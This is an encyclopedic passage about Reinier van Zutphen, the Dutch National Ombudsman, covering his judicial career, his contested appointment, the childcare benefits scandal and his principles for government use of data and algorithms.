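# Reinier van Zutphen, National Ombudsman of the Netherlands since 2015

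## From judge to National Ombudsman

Reinier van Zutphen is a Dutch jurist and former judge who has been National Ombudsman of the Netherlands (Nationale ombudsman) since 1 April 2015. His second six-year term ends on 1 April 2027, according to *Reinier van Zutphen to step down after second term as National Ombudsman* (European Network of Ombudsmen, 2026). The ombudsman investigates complaints about how public bodies treat people, such as when a tax office stops a payment without explanation or a municipality leaves letters unanswered. People with such complaints can sometimes go to court, but a judge assesses whether a decision was lawful, and much of what goes wrong between people and officials involves no decision that can be appealed. The ombudsman applies a wider standard, proper conduct (behoorlijkheid), which requires more than obeying the law.

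The office received about 27,000 complaints in 2024, which Van Zutphen does not think is many for a country of 18 million. People who distrust the government, struggle with the language or cannot manage digital forms do not easily reach him, he said in an interview in Van Harten, Muis and De Boer's *Wat als ze ons niet vertrouwen?* (2025), an issue of a journal for the Dutch courts.

### The office and its powers

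Parliament created the post with the National Ombudsman Act, the *Wet van 4 februari 1981, houdende instelling van het ambt van Nationale ombudsman* (1981, available on the Eerste Kamer's site). According to the National Ombudsman, the constitution has also set out the post's main duties since 1999. Under the Act, the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer), the directly elected chamber of parliament, appoints the ombudsman for six years. The vice-president of the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, and the presidents of the Supreme Court and the Court of Audit first draw up a list of at least three names. The House decides how much weight to give the list, and can reappoint a sitting ombudsman without one.

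An ombudsman may not hold elected office or a salaried public post, or practise as a lawyer or notary. The House must dismiss him when he reaches seventy, and also in cases such as a criminal conviction, bankruptcy or lasting illness. It must also dismiss him if, in its own judgement, he has seriously damaged the trust that people should be able to place in him.

His remit covers ministers, the police and most other administrative bodies, including those on the Caribbean islands of Bonaire, Sint Eustatius and Saba. It also covers provinces, municipalities and water boards, unless they have set up their own complaints body. An official's conduct at work counts as that of the body that employs him, so a complaint about a rude municipal clerk is a complaint about the municipality. Van Zutphen told Van Harten that he can examine how a court registry answers the telephone or sends out summonses,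 but not what judges do. Deputies deal with children's rights and, where the House has appointed one for the purpose, with veterans.

He can also open an investigation on his own initiative, without a complaint. He can have the police bring in a witness who ignores a lawful summons. Ministers can bar him from particular places if they think a visit would harm state security.

An investigation by the National Ombudsman ends in a judgement and, often, recommendations, but he cannot compel the public body to act on them. In December 2014, shortly before Van Zutphen took office, two members of the House, Schouw and Van Raak, wrote in *Motie van de leden Schouw en Van Raak* (2014) that it was unclear what happened to the recommendations in practice, and asked the government to report on the results. Three months later Frank van Dooren, the acting ombudsman, gave the House some examples of results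 in a speech printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag Nationale ombudsman 2014* (2015). An initiative by the office in 2013 had led to rules that let people pay fines in instalments. The minister of social affairs was also amending a law on benefit fraud under which people who reported a change a few days late received the same punishment as deliberate cheats. The highest court had ruled against that practice too, so it is hard to tell how much the ombudsman contributed to the amendment.

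For years, when young people applied for social assistance, municipalities had to send them away for four weeks to look for work or training. In 2025 the senate passed a law that relaxed this rule. The National Ombudsman's office says this was partly at its urging.

### Three decades in the courts

Van Zutphen was born in Wageningen in 1960 and studied at Erasmus Law School in Rotterdam from 1978 to 1985. In 1986 he began a six-year training course for judges, according to the CV that the European Ombudsman published as *Reinier van Zutphen, National Ombudsman of the Netherlands*. He finished it as a legal secretary at the European Court of Justice in Luxembourg from 1990 to 1992. He told Groot (2015), in an interview for a Dutch foundation for legal cooperation, that his work there was to check that every member state interpreted and applied European law in the same way. This posting led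 to work in Estonia, which was preparing to join the Union. For about two years after his return, he flew there every six weeks for three or four days to teach European law to judges and prosecutors.

He became a judge in 1992 and sat in Almelo, Amsterdam, Curaçao, Alkmaar and Utrecht. His time on Curaçao seems to have influenced his view of judicial independence. Van Zutphen told Groot about a conference at which a judge from Mali explained that he could do his job only because he worked in the village where he had grown up, where people knew and trusted him. Van Zutphen and his Dutch colleagues immediately replied that in the Netherlands such ties might count as a risk to a judge's independence. But Van Zutphen had worked in similar conditions on Curaçao, where the community was so small that everyone knew who the judge was and what he was there to do. He concluded that independence has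 an entirely different meaning in such a place.

From 2007 to 2012 he chaired the Dutch Association for the Judiciary, the professional body of judges and prosecutors. By 2011 he was also vice-president of the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal (College van Beroep voor het bedrijfsleven), and in 2012 he became its president. The tribunal decides social and economic disputes, typically between a business and a public authority that has fined it, refused it a subsidy or regulated its market. Marseille and Wever, in *De vier hoogste bestuursrechters over de bestuursrechtspraak nu en in de toekomst* (2019), count it among the country's four highest administrative courts. Much like the ombudsman, its judges assess whether a public body has treated someone as it should, but they apply only the law and their rulings are binding.

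A career table beside Jan Tromp's *Labrador voor de kleine man*, a profile in the newspaper de Volkskrant of December 2015, puts the last posts on the wrong lines, listing Van Zutphen as ombudsman from 2009 and as a judge in Utrecht from 2015. The House of Representatives' *National Ombudsman Reinier van Zutphen officially sworn in* (2015) dates the association post from 2007 to 2012 and the tribunal post from 2012. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Dutch parliament appoints Van Zutphen as National Ombudsman* gives the same date for the tribunal.

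Alongside his work as a judge, he taught at the judiciary's training centre from 2005, and he later chaired the supervisory board of the legal aid offices and the trustees of the bar exam. His CV contains no post in a ministry or municipality. By 2015 Van Zutphen knew the Dutch administration well, but as a judge hearing cases in which it had to defend its actions.

### What he said as a judge

As head of the association, he had a public platform, which he used to challenge his own profession as well as politicians. In 2009 he told the newspaper NRC Handelsblad that if people had the impression that judges were still a closed shop, covering for one another because they knew each other so well, judges had to put an end to it. He said that the citizen wants an account. Tromp, who quotes the interview, took it as a sign that Van Zutphen was already an ombudsman of sorts before his appointment.

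Two years later he criticised the cabinet. The coalition parties had agreed that court users would pay for the courts from 2013, which meant steep rises in court fees. Until then, general taxation had covered most of the cost of civil and administrative cases. The government set out the plan in the memorandum to its bill, the Tweede Kamer's *Wijziging van de Algemene wet bestuursrecht, de Wet griffierechten burgerlijke zaken*. More than 500 lawyers demonstrated in The Hague on 14 September 2011 against the fees and cuts to legal aid, as Droogleever Fortuyn and Jak reported in *Protest op het Plein* (2011).

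Van Zutphen told the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer, in blunt language for a judge, that the plan was "unbelievably stupid" and disastrous. He argued that a plumber who must first lay out three times the money to collect an unpaid bill has little legal protection left. He also argued that a government crosses a line when it makes it impossible for citizens to take it to court. The case for making users pay has some force when two companies fight over a contract, but much less when one of the parties is the state, which also sets the court fees. This second argument carries over most directly to the work of an ombudsman.

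In the same interview he attacked the cabinet's plan for minimum sentences, this time over evidence. He said policymakers had not investigated whether society was as unsafe as they claimed, or whether strict rules would make it safer. In his view they simply trusted a rule to change behaviour, and he called belief in the rule "the worst thing that can happen to you". The remark is surprising from a judge, whose job is to apply rules, but judges also see what happens to people when a rule doesn't suit their case.

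### Fifteen months without an ombudsman

The post that Van Zutphen filled became vacant at the end of 2013. His predecessor Alex Brenninkmeijer, ombudsman since 2005, had accepted a seat on the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the European Union spends its money. In his resignation letter (Nationale ombudsman, 2013), he gave that appointment, from 1 January 2014, as his reason and called his eight years in office a privilege. According to Tromp, criticism from politicians had become too much for him two years into his second term. A member of the governing liberal party had said in 2012 that if Brenninkmeijer wanted to overhaul the House, he should go into politics himself. Tromp does not quote Brenninkmeijer as saying he left because of the criticism, but politicians were irritated with him, and their irritation shaped the search for a successor.

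On 19 December 2013 the House released Brenninkmeijer and made Van Dooren, one of his deputies, acting ombudsman from the new year. Thirty people applied for the permanent post, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Benoeming Nationale ombudsman* (2014). A subcommittee interviewed six of them in April 2014 and unanimously chose Guido van Woerkom, director of the motoring organisation ANWB. Van Woerkom later said that the members who picked him had wanted something other than another stern jurist.

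The House made Van Woerkom's nomination public on 28 May, and it drew opposition at once. In 2010 he had told a conference of lease-car managers that he would rather his wife did not take taxis, because the driver might be Moroccan. He had since apologised, but a Moroccan community organisation called him unsuitable and asked members to vote against him, as DutchNews reported in *Dutch Moroccans oppose new ombudsman, citing taxi slur* (2014). The House still elected him on 5 June, with 91 of the 102 valid votes, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming Benoeming Nationale ombudsman*. Nine members wrote down the name of Brenninkmeijer, who had already left, and 42 of the 144 who had signed in cast no valid vote.

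Then news came out about Van Woerkom's severance payment from the ANWB, which the International Ombudsman Institute put at more than 300,000 euros. On 17 June, Van Woerkom (2014) wrote to the Speaker that he would not take the oath. He defended the payment as consistent with promises made in 2011, but wrote that an ombudsman had to be above all doubt and that he no longer was.

The procedure had also gone wrong when staff mistakenly placed the full list of recommended candidates, including their names, in a confidential file that members could consult. On 18 June the media published the names of applicants. The House reported the leak to criminal investigators, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Gang van zaken omtrent de benoeming van een Nationale ombudsman* (2015).

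In September 2014 the House started again with a new committee, which had to include a member from every political group, according to NL Times's *Search is on for new national Ombudsman* (2014). This time 65 people applied. The three office-holders sent their list of candidates on 16 December, and the committee interviewed everyone on it on 12 January 2015. Two candidates had a second interview on 20 January. In its letter of 29 January, the Tweede Kamer's *Benoeming Nationale ombudsman* (2015), the committee put forward only Van Zutphen and asked the Speaker to give members confidential access to his application letter and CV. It did not request the same access to the list of other candidates. Tromp writes that Van Zutphen had become keener on the job as the procedure went on.

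The House voted on 3 February. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming brief benoeming Nationale ombudsman*, Van Zutphen needed 68 votes and got 129 of the 134 valid ones, while two members still voted for Van Woerkom. Van Zutphen was a jurist, although the search had set out to avoid one. He took the oath on 31 March 2015 and started work the next day.

Van Dooren had expected to hand over much sooner and had put off his retirement several times. In his farewell speech to the House, Van Dooren, whose first name is Franciscus, called himself an interim pope. He left his successor much unfinished work. Complaints about the tax authority had risen by 31 per cent in 2014, to more than 6,600, largely because of the branch that pays out allowances, including the childcare benefits that later became the subject of a scandal. An inquiry into the jailing of people who had not paid their fines had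 just begun. Some of the reports published in Van Zutphen's first year therefore began under Van Dooren, and Tromp credits Van Dooren, as acting ombudsman, with most of the work behind a severe report on personal care budgets that August.

Van Zutphen's reappointment five years later took a few minutes. On 24 November 2020, the House agreed to the Speaker's proposal to skip the written ballot and follow the home affairs committee, which wanted him to stay on from 1 April 2021 (Tweede Kamer, *Stemming brief Herbenoeming van de Nationale ombudsman*, 2020). When he took the oath for his second term, there was one person in the public gallery, and the Speaker kept her distance as she told him there were flowers.

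## How he thinks an ombudsman should press government

Van Zutphen took over an office that Alex Brenninkmeijer had used to criticise politicians loudly and often. In April 2015 Brenninkmeijer gave his inaugural lecture as a part-time professor in Utrecht and summarised it on the radio. He said so many subjects had become political that people had stopped thinking about them, and every policy had to look tough. He mentioned shelter for asylum seekers, and gas drilling in the northern province of Groningen, where for decades money had taken priority over residents' safety. Tromp reports that he thought politicians were not open to criticism of politics and found this oppressive.

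If he was right, a tactful ombudsman is easy to ignore, because a minister can thank him for his report and carry on as before. An ombudsman who picks a public fight at least lets voters and the House know that something is wrong, and he speaks for people who have no other way to reach a minister. But politicians may come to see him as an opponent. Pieter Litjens, the liberal member who told Brenninkmeijer to go into politics, also said that citizens were entitled to a "neutral" ombudsman and that it did no harm to leave something unsaid for once.

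Van Zutphen, who came to the job from the courts, said in 2015 that a judge's words have to be acceptable to all parties, including the loser. He thought an ombudsman's work was not very different. When NRC asked whether he could picture himself lecturing a minister, he said he wasn't going to do that at all and didn't like it. A practical argument for this restraint is that the ombudsman cannot compel anyone. He depends on the officials whose work he has criticised, and people who feel humiliated tend to defend what they did.

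Tromp doubted that this was enough. Eight months into Van Zutphen's term, Tromp searched the ombudsman's website for Henriquez, a man who had died that June after police in The Hague put him in a neck hold, and found nothing. A search for gas drilling turned up one item, from 2002. Tromp likened Van Zutphen to a labrador, watchful in a domesticated way, rather than a lion or a lamb, and thought the political elite would probably like him better than his predecessor.

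Two people who knew Van Zutphen from earlier work defended him. René Westra, a former board member of the Arnhem appeal court, said he was hard when he needed to be but did not polarise. The lawyer Winfried van den Muijsenbergh said an ombudsman had to pick his battles, and that he had often wondered whether Brenninkmeijer's tone was necessary. Neither man was impartial, but Tromp's searches are also weak evidence, because the justice inspectorate was already investigating the neck hold and eight months is a short time.

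### Complaints that nobody makes

Van Zutphen talked more about people who never complain than about tone. Less than a month after taking the oath, he set out his plans in an interview with Doornbos (2015), *Interview met Reinier van Zutphen. Actief op zoek naar klachten*. More than two thousand people had had to leave the Netherlands the previous year, some against their will, and none had complained to his office. He did not take this to mean that all was well, and said he would look for people who did not know how to reach an ombudsman, had become discouraged, or kept quiet because they depended on the body that had treated them badly. He planned to spend a day or two each month on the road.

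On 5 October 2023, van Zutphen testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy and public services (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor*, 2023). He joked that the typical complainant was a white, older, well-educated man, "probably an ombudsman". He said people in debt are often too ashamed to ask their municipality for help, and people who never ask won't complain about its response. By the time he testified, about 900 debt advisers, officials, academics and others were telling his office what they saw in their daily work.

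He also told the House in a 2021 speech, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanbieding van het jaarverslag van de Nationale ombudsman over het jaar 2020*, that different people need help at different times. Politicians had often spoken of a capable 80 per cent of the population and a fixed 20 per cent who could not keep up, but he said the 20 per cent sometimes includes people caring for a relative, sometimes people in debt, and sometimes parents who receive benefits.

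The other part of his method is to step in early. He told Doornbos that an official should first find out how each side sees the problem and how the two views connect before choosing a solution. Turning the matter into a legal case comes third, and only where necessary, because lawsuits take long and often don't produce the result people hoped for. He also saw a danger that the person across the table, over whom the official has power, may feel overwhelmed and accept less than the law provides. To prevent this, he wanted officials to have a proper conversation with people, whereas some municipalities already used the talk about home care merely to announce how many hours someone would get.

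Informal solutions are quick and often kind, but they also leave no public judgement from which other people with the same problem could benefit. Van Zutphen did not raise this drawback in that interview. He testified that the office helps most of the people who contact it each year find the right desk at the body concerned. It intervenes itself in a few thousand cases and investigates about a hundred in depth. Once a complainant is satisfied, the law allows the office to stop, and it writes no report.

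### Fines, care budgets and fraud

One of Van Zutphen's first big reports, in 2015, was about people the state jailed to make them pay fines. The owner of an uninsured moped got a fine of 330 euros. If he didn't pay, it could soon rise to 990 euros, and then he could be jailed. Tromp points out that he still owed the money when he got out. Jail time for an unpaid criminal court fine, by contrast, cancels the debt. Van Zutphen found that people with money problems did not belong in prison, and that the state was violating the European Convention on Human Rights by locking them up.

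By his figures, the number of people jailed fell from 30,000 a year to a few hundred. This is his clearest success, but he did not take the credit for it at the inquiry. He said that police officers in Rotterdam had stopped picking people up and judges in Amsterdam had rejected the prosecutors' requests, and that neither he nor any one brave official could have done it alone.

The August 2015 report on personal care budgets, which people use to hire their own carers, concluded that the cabinet had seriously lost sight of citizens' interests. Its harshest words, about "political toughness" and a drive for efficiency, reflect Van Dooren's findings, so the report is weak evidence of Van Zutphen's own willingness to confront the government. Six years later, Van Zutphen still cited it to the House as an example of the misery that administrative systems cause.

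He also inherited Van Dooren's report on the benefit fraud law. In 2017 the legislature scrapped the minimum fine and gave agencies more room to issue warnings, but it did not accept the recommendation to send more cases to the criminal courts. The law had raised the threshold for criminal cases from 10,000 to 50,000 euros. Agencies imposed the fines themselves in cases below that threshold, and people lost the protection of a judge who could fit the punishment to their circumstances. Van Zutphen told the inquiry that as a former criminal judge he agreed with the recommendation, but he could not remember ever discussing it with the minister or the House.

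Van Zutphen had more success with Q fever, an infection people catch from livestock. He urged ministers to make a concrete gesture to patients who felt the government did not recognise what had happened to them. The cabinet adopted his recommendations and set aside 10 million euros, according to the Nationale ombudsman.

### The childcare benefits scandal

The case that raised the most doubts about his method began before he took office. In September 2014 the tax authority's benefits office, which was investigating a childminding agency, abruptly stopped paying childcare benefit to parents who used the agency. It also made them repay money and refused to consider new applications. Van Zutphen opened an own-initiative investigation after someone brought him such cases. On 9 August 2017 three of his investigators reported in *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder,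 2017) that the office had been disproportionately harsh to 232 families. The families had no chance to show that they had done nothing wrong, and Van Zutphen told the inquiry that they stood condemned before the process had started.

He recommended that the benefits office follow the proper procedure in future, apologise to the families and offer them some compensation. The Council of State, which is also a supreme administrative court, had just ruled that the office should have considered the new applications. His most far-reaching recommendation was that the office apply this ruling within three months to objections it had already rejected and to pending appeals, and keep him informed. Otherwise only parents with the stamina to go to the highest court would benefit.

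In the memo *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang de juridische gevolgen van excuses aan burgers* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2017), officials wrote to the state secretary about the legal consequences of apologising. The government conceded to Pieter Omtzigt, a member of the House, that its approach had caused individual parents "inconvenience" (Tweede Kamer, 2017), although their sudden debts could run to tens of thousands of euros. In November the head of the tax authority replied to Van Zutphen, accepting most of his recommendations, according to Van Zutphen's testimony, but refusing to reassess the old cases. The state secretary sent the reply on to the House (Snel, 2017).

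Van Zutphen told the inquiry that at that point he did not need progress reports about something the office was not going to do. "I knew enough," he said. But he was more persistent than this suggests. The Belastingdienst's *Reactie op uw vragen* (2018) records that his staff met the officials in January 2018. In April he wrote again to ask about the apologies and the number of objections and appeals, and the Belastingdienst answered in *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2018). Nextens, a tax news site, reported that after the Council of State later ruled in favour of one of the families, he asked Snel to find a solution for all of them.

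He also complained that the House's finance committee never took up his offer to discuss his report. That may be true, but the committee did put written questions about the report to the government in March 2018, and it received answers two months later (Tweede Kamer, 2018).

Herderscheê, a former Volkskrant journalist, had told the inquiry that the report was shelved and that the ombudsman could have done more to publicise it. Van Zutphen answered that he had sent it to the House and the state secretary and had received promises. He asked whether he should have organised a popular uprising, and said that as far as he was concerned, he was finished.

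He was harder on himself about the scope of the investigation. In 2017 there was talk that the problem might be bigger, but he insisted on looking only at this one agency. It later turned out that the benefits office had been treating parents this way systematically. He said that if he had the case again, he would ask whether there were more like it. Parents from other cases did come to his office after the report, and whenever his staff intervened, the benefits office put things right. Because thousands of complaints did not follow, he assumed that it was keeping its promises, although he knew well that people who don't complain are not necessarily content. Each early, informal solution helped one family but made the wider pattern harder to see.

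The state's attempt to compensate the parents then produced new complaints. In 2022 he reported that some parents would have to wait until 2026 for their turn. A year later he compared ten compensation schemes and found that the government often makes the same mistakes and loses sight of the victims. His findings led to a government programme that pools experience from such schemes. At the inquiry he described a young man who had spent his student loan on food because of the scandal. Officials had asked the man for a notarised document to prove it.

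He had a similar objection to how the state treated people in Groningen, where gas extraction had caused damage. The state admitted fault, then paid residents to hire lawyers and sue it. He called this an abuse of the courts, arguing that a government that knows it has done wrong should first try to solve the problem itself.

### A wider remit, but no more force

Van Zutphen also worries that an ombudsman can investigate less and less. He may only look at administrative bodies, so when a municipality hands a task to a private company, people can lose the right to complain to him. During the pandemic, businesses that received state support through a government agency could object to its decisions and go to an administrative court. Those that received it through a regional development company could only go to a civil court, where the fee alone started at more than 500 euros, and almost none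 of them did.

In October 2022 the home affairs minister promised the House a review of whether the ombudsman needed wider powers. Van Zutphen discussed the review with a later minister, Judith Uitermark, in February 2025, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Verzendversie Kamerbrief verkenning Nationale ombudsman* (2025). She gave her conclusions on 30 June in the ministry's *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). She preferred to let him investigate private organisations that carry out public tasks, as the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law had recommended in 2019. The constitution allows this, but the legislature would have to choose the policy areas. She named income security, law enforcement and care as candidates, and promised a first outline for early 2026.

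After almost three years, the review had produced a preferred direction but no bill. Even the full extension would only have let him make recommendations to more organisations, which could still have rejected his recommendations.

### Promises the government cannot keep

Van Zutphen told the inquiry he had learned that he could not do the big things alone. In January 2026 he wrote a paper with the heads of the Court of Audit, which checks government spending, and the Council of State for the parties negotiating a new coalition. *Naar een realistische overheid* argues that governments increasingly announce plans they could have known would fail, because there isn't enough staff or money to carry them out or because they conflict with the law. When the plans do fail, people get into trouble and trust the government less.

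Asylum policy is one of their examples. In 21 of 23 years, the government had budgeted too little for the agency that houses asylum seekers. The cabinet then announced the strictest asylum policy ever and cut the agency's budget, expecting fewer people to come. In 2025 it had to find an extra 900 million euros, partly for emergency shelter. Another example is the compensation of parents in the childcare benefits scandal. The law set deadlines that already could not be met when it took effect. In 2025 the cabinet stood by its promise to help everyone by 2027, although a committee had advised dropping it.

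Van Zutphen and his co-authors want politicians to show what they are giving up when money or staff are short, to involve from the start the agencies that must carry out a plan, and to simplify the law. They also want those agencies to be able to show a "red card" to a measure that is unworkable. On 14 January they explained these proposals to the leaders of the parties D66, VVD and CDA (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2026). In March Van Zutphen sent the paper to the senate committee considering the asylum bills, with a letter (Nationale ombudsman, *Asielwetsvoorstellen*, 2026).

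Brenninkmeijer might have agreed with most of the paper, which criticizes politicians on one of the subjects he had named in 2015. But Van Zutphen delivered it together with others, at the negotiators' invitation.

### Method or lack of power

Van Zutphen testified that ministers and members of the House generally accept his conclusions but ignore his recommendations. His office tracks when members mention the ombudsman. They often do so in a motion a day or two after a report comes out, which he takes to mean that they have read the newspaper and not the report. He waited a year and a half for a response to his reports on people living on the minimum income. The office now returns to old subjects to see what has changed. In September 2026 he found that Sinti, Roma and Travellers were hardly better off than in 2017.

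He puts this down to the limits of his office. He can make a public body account for itself, but only with the House's help, and he cannot make it obey. The childcare benefits scandal supports him on the last point. Brenninkmeijer had warned as early as 2010 about what happens to parents when the state suddenly stops their benefits, and the tax authority did not listen to him either. Speaking out more in 2017 might have drawn more attention to the report, but it could not have forced the tax authority to reopen closed cases.

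Van Zutphen has also become less gentle than he was when Tromp described him in 2015. At the inquiry he said that the benefits office apparently did not care what happened to the parents, though he admitted under questioning that nobody had told him this and that he had inferred it from the office's letters to them. He also told the politicians there that ministers who defended the fraud policy as a political choice had not understood the rule of law, because politicians may never decide to violate fundamental rights.

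But some things were within his control. He has access to all government documents except state secrets, and he could have asked in 2017 whether other parents were in the same position. The law also requires a public body to give reasons when it rejects a recommendation, and he admitted that his office should check much better whether bodies that don't reject a recommendation actually follow it. These are faults in his method, but not the one Tromp had worried about, since Van Zutphen could have asked a broader question just as politely.

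## His position on government data and algorithms

In 2017 Van Zutphen investigated a complaint from a woman who kept receiving fines and road tax bills for several cars that were not hers. The tax authority, the vehicle registration authority (RDW) and the agency that collects fines (CJIB) corrected the mistake when she first contacted them, but then more fines arrived. The agencies told her they could cancel the fines and the tax but do nothing else for her.

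The cause came out only after Van Zutphen's staff brought the three agencies together. According to ProDemos' *Uitwerking casus Nationale ombudsman voor docenten* (2022), teaching material from a Dutch centre for civic education, the owner of the cars had registered them with false details, so the agencies could not trace him when fines and tax fell due. Each agency then searched for him separately, and one of the tools they used was an algorithm. When the algorithm could not find the right person, it searched by name and date of birth for someone else who matched, according to the Nationale ombudsman's *Een burger is geen dataset* (2021).

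The woman's surname and date of birth matched those the owner had given, but her date of birth was fictitious. People who come to the Netherlands without a known birthday are registered as born on 1 January or 1 July, so a match on one of those dates proves much less than usual. Because the agencies' systems exchanged data, the fines kept coming back.

Officials noticed that something was wrong and several times issued no fine after checking by hand, but nobody asked why the system kept flagging this woman. The software was working as designed but using false data.

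The RDW eventually removed the number plates from her name. The CJIB had the police add an alert to their records, so that officers who spot one of the cars can stop and identify the driver. The RDW also warned the parking service, which might still be using an outdated system, and sent the woman flowers and a gift card. Van Zutphen upheld her complaint. He found that the agencies should not have written to her based on two matching details, and that each had looked for a fault only in its own system. The government said this could not happen again, because since 2014 people have needed a citizen service number to register a car. That stops this kind of fraud, but wrong data can still get into government records in other ways.

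### More than the law requires

Van Zutphen used the case as the main example in *Een burger is geen dataset* ("A citizen is not a dataset"), which he published on 2 March 2021. It is an ombudsman vision, a set of principles he will expect public bodies to follow.

Government bodies already had plenty of rules to follow. European law protects personal data, and the Court of Audit and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had both published guidance on algorithms earlier that year. In 2020 a court had ruled that SyRI, a government risk-flagging system that turned out to focus on poor neighbourhoods, violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Van Zutphen supported these rules but thought they often left out the citizen's point of view. The government was collecting more information about people, who found it increasingly hard to see how that information was used.

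The car case supports his position better than this general worry about trust. A judge can overturn a fine, but the agencies were already cancelling the woman's fines, and she still had no way to stop the next one.

Van Zutphen asked public bodies to be clear, accessible and solution-oriented. To meet the first standard, a public body has to know which data and algorithms it uses, what it uses them for, and how they affect people, even if it bought them from a company. It should tell the public about them without being asked. Anyone who receives a decision should be able to find out how it was made, which data was used and who can correct a mistake. He accepted that the police and intelligence services cannot always share such information, but he still expected them to consider the effects on people.

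To be accessible, a public body has to find out who the people behind the data are and what they need, and involve them in developing and using algorithms. An agency that receives a complaint should sort out the error with the other agencies itself instead of sending the person from one agency to the next. To be solution-oriented, a public body has to decide in advance when not to use a system, watch for errors while it runs, and make sure people can get out of it.

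### The stop button

Van Zutphen wanted automated processes to have a stop button, so that an official who sees that something is wrong can take the case out of the process and judge it separately. The person concerned should be able to trigger this too. He also wanted the system itself to flag unwanted results as early as possible, and wanted it to be clear who is responsible for finding a solution.

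A stop button would have let the woman report the second batch of fines and required an official to find out why the system kept picking her. But Van Zutphen did not set a deadline for the official or say whether the state must stop collecting the money in the meantime. Both matter because unpaid fines in the Netherlands rise quickly, as he had found in 2015.

He also set the rule that algorithms should support officials, not replace them. Officials need the freedom to depart from what the computer suggests, and an employer who lets them use that freedom. He added in a footnote that human intervention becomes more important as the impact on people grows. The car case shows that this rule is not enough on its own. Officials held back some of the fines, but they looked only at the result and not at the data that had produced it.

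### What the agencies told him

Van Zutphen's staff studied earlier research, talked to public bodies and experts, and had a research agency interview thirty citizens by telephone or online. One interviewee felt that you can still argue with a human being, but that a machine's decision is final. Another had disliked it when the tax authority began filling in parts of the tax return, but no longer minded. Thirty long interviews give a good idea of what people worry about, but not of how common each worry is.

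The staff also asked four agencies how they used algorithms: the police, the tax authority, the employee insurance agency UWV and the Social Insurance Bank (SVB), which pays child benefit and state pensions. The investigators relied on the agencies' own accounts and did not test the systems.

All four said they weighed or checked the results of a data analysis before using them. One attached a warning to striking results so that the official handling the case would take extra care. Another tried to keep unusual cases out of the system from the start. Some no longer used ethnicity, nationality or postcode. No example of an algorithm directly harming someone came up in the conversations. Officials manually assessed cases that could turn out badly for a person.

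The agencies' answers are hard to reconcile with the car case, which involved the tax authority. An algorithm had picked out the wrong woman, and manual checks had not stopped the problem. Perhaps the agencies were thinking of formal decisions, whereas her trouble began earlier, with a search for a name. The childcare benefits scandal, which Van Zutphen also mentions in the report, is another reason to doubt that their answers are complete.

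None of the four involved citizens directly in developing or using algorithms. They relied on panels, satisfaction surveys and what their front-line staff heard, though most were open to doing more. Some thought that citizens would need technical knowledge to contribute, or that algorithms that only supported the service did not really affect citizens. Citizens may need technical knowledge to help build a model, but the woman did not need to understand the software to tell the agencies that the cars were not hers and that the fines had started again.

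### The government's reply

Raymond Knops, the state secretary for the interior, discussed the report with Van Zutphen in April 2021 and replied on 11 May in the Ministerie van BZK's *Rapport De burger is geen dataset* (2021). He endorsed all three principles. He was funding a project by Amsterdam, Rotterdam, Utrecht and others that would help public bodies set up public registers of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam already had one, which Van Zutphen had cited as an example. Knops admitted that a register means little to people who do not know what an algorithm is, and planned further policy to deal with this.

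He also mentioned a new contact point for errors in government records, which helps people correct wrong data and repair the resulting damage. This was probably the most useful part of his letter for someone in the woman's position.

Knops was less definite about the stop button. One already existed in services for people with complex problems, but only municipalities could use it, when they got stuck in dealings with other public bodies. Knops said he would learn from it and see whether something similar could work for decisions that algorithms make without human intervention. He thus agreed with Van Zutphen on the principles but did not commit to the one measure that would have let citizens interrupt the process themselves. He offered agencies tools, including a human rights assessment for algorithms that was still being developed, but did not announce any duty to use them.

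A case in the annual report for 2025 by the Nationale ombudsman (2026) suggests that the police still had much to improve. A man found out that they had requested his details from the population register hundreds of times, sometimes on days when he was helping to organise a demonstration. They had also asked for details of children he does not have. The police refused to handle his complaint, arguing that their systems had made the requests automatically and that no officer's conduct was involved. Van Zutphen investigated and found that the complaint did concern officers' conduct and that the systems did not meet the legal requirements. He upheld the complaint about the refusal and drew the data protection authority's attention to his report.

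An entry in the police's counterterrorism register is even harder to challenge, because people usually do not know they are in it. Van Zutphen called the registration process a black box in 2024. The minister of justice has since tightened the procedure for issuing alerts about people, but the justice inspectorate still had no access to the register when Van Zutphen raised the matter again in 2025.

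In the same annual report, Van Zutphen named poorly explained automated decisions and discrimination through artificial intelligence among the problems digitalisation can cause. His office was still working out what part digitalisation plays in the complaints it receives, so it probably could not say how often an algorithm was involved. The report also mentioned AI as a possible reason why the number of visitors to his website fell from about 628,000 in 2024 to 475,000 in 2025, because search engines now answer many questions themselves and fewer people click through.

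### People who cannot use digital services

Before he wrote about algorithms, Van Zutphen was concerned about people who could not deal with a digital government. In the Nationale ombudsman's *Het verdwijnen van de blauwe envelop* (2016), he investigated the tax authority's move from letters in blue envelopes to digital messages. The IT magazine Computable reported his conclusion that the tax authority was going too fast and had lost sight of people who could not or did not want to receive messages digitally. He said on television that he had nothing against digital post, but that there must always be a second way, such as a letter (Computable).

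In an early annual report, the National Ombudsman pointed out that more than two million people in the country had low literacy. He wrote that asking people to do something they are known to be unable to do was improper by its nature.

In *Hoezo MijnOverheid*, his office's 2017 report on the government's digital mailbox, Van Zutphen described people who missed messages from public bodies and then faced high fines. Later, in his office's *DigiD helpt niet mee*, about the login for government websites, he wrote that there had been improvements but that he still regularly heard from people who had problems.

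In 2025 households could apply only online for help from an emergency fund for energy bills. Van Zutphen warned that this might shut out 2.6 million people without the digital skills to apply, as well as more than 250,000 whose finances are managed by an administrator. He had similar objections to the toll for a new tunnel near Rotterdam. A trip costs 1.51 euros, and drivers without a subscription have 72 hours to pay online. Since December 2025 those who miss the deadline have had to pay 9 euros for a reminder, and those who ignore the reminder are fined 35 euros. He questioned whether requiring online payment was lawful, since the general law on public administration normally requires a paper alternative and payment by bank transfer.

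### Benefits without an application

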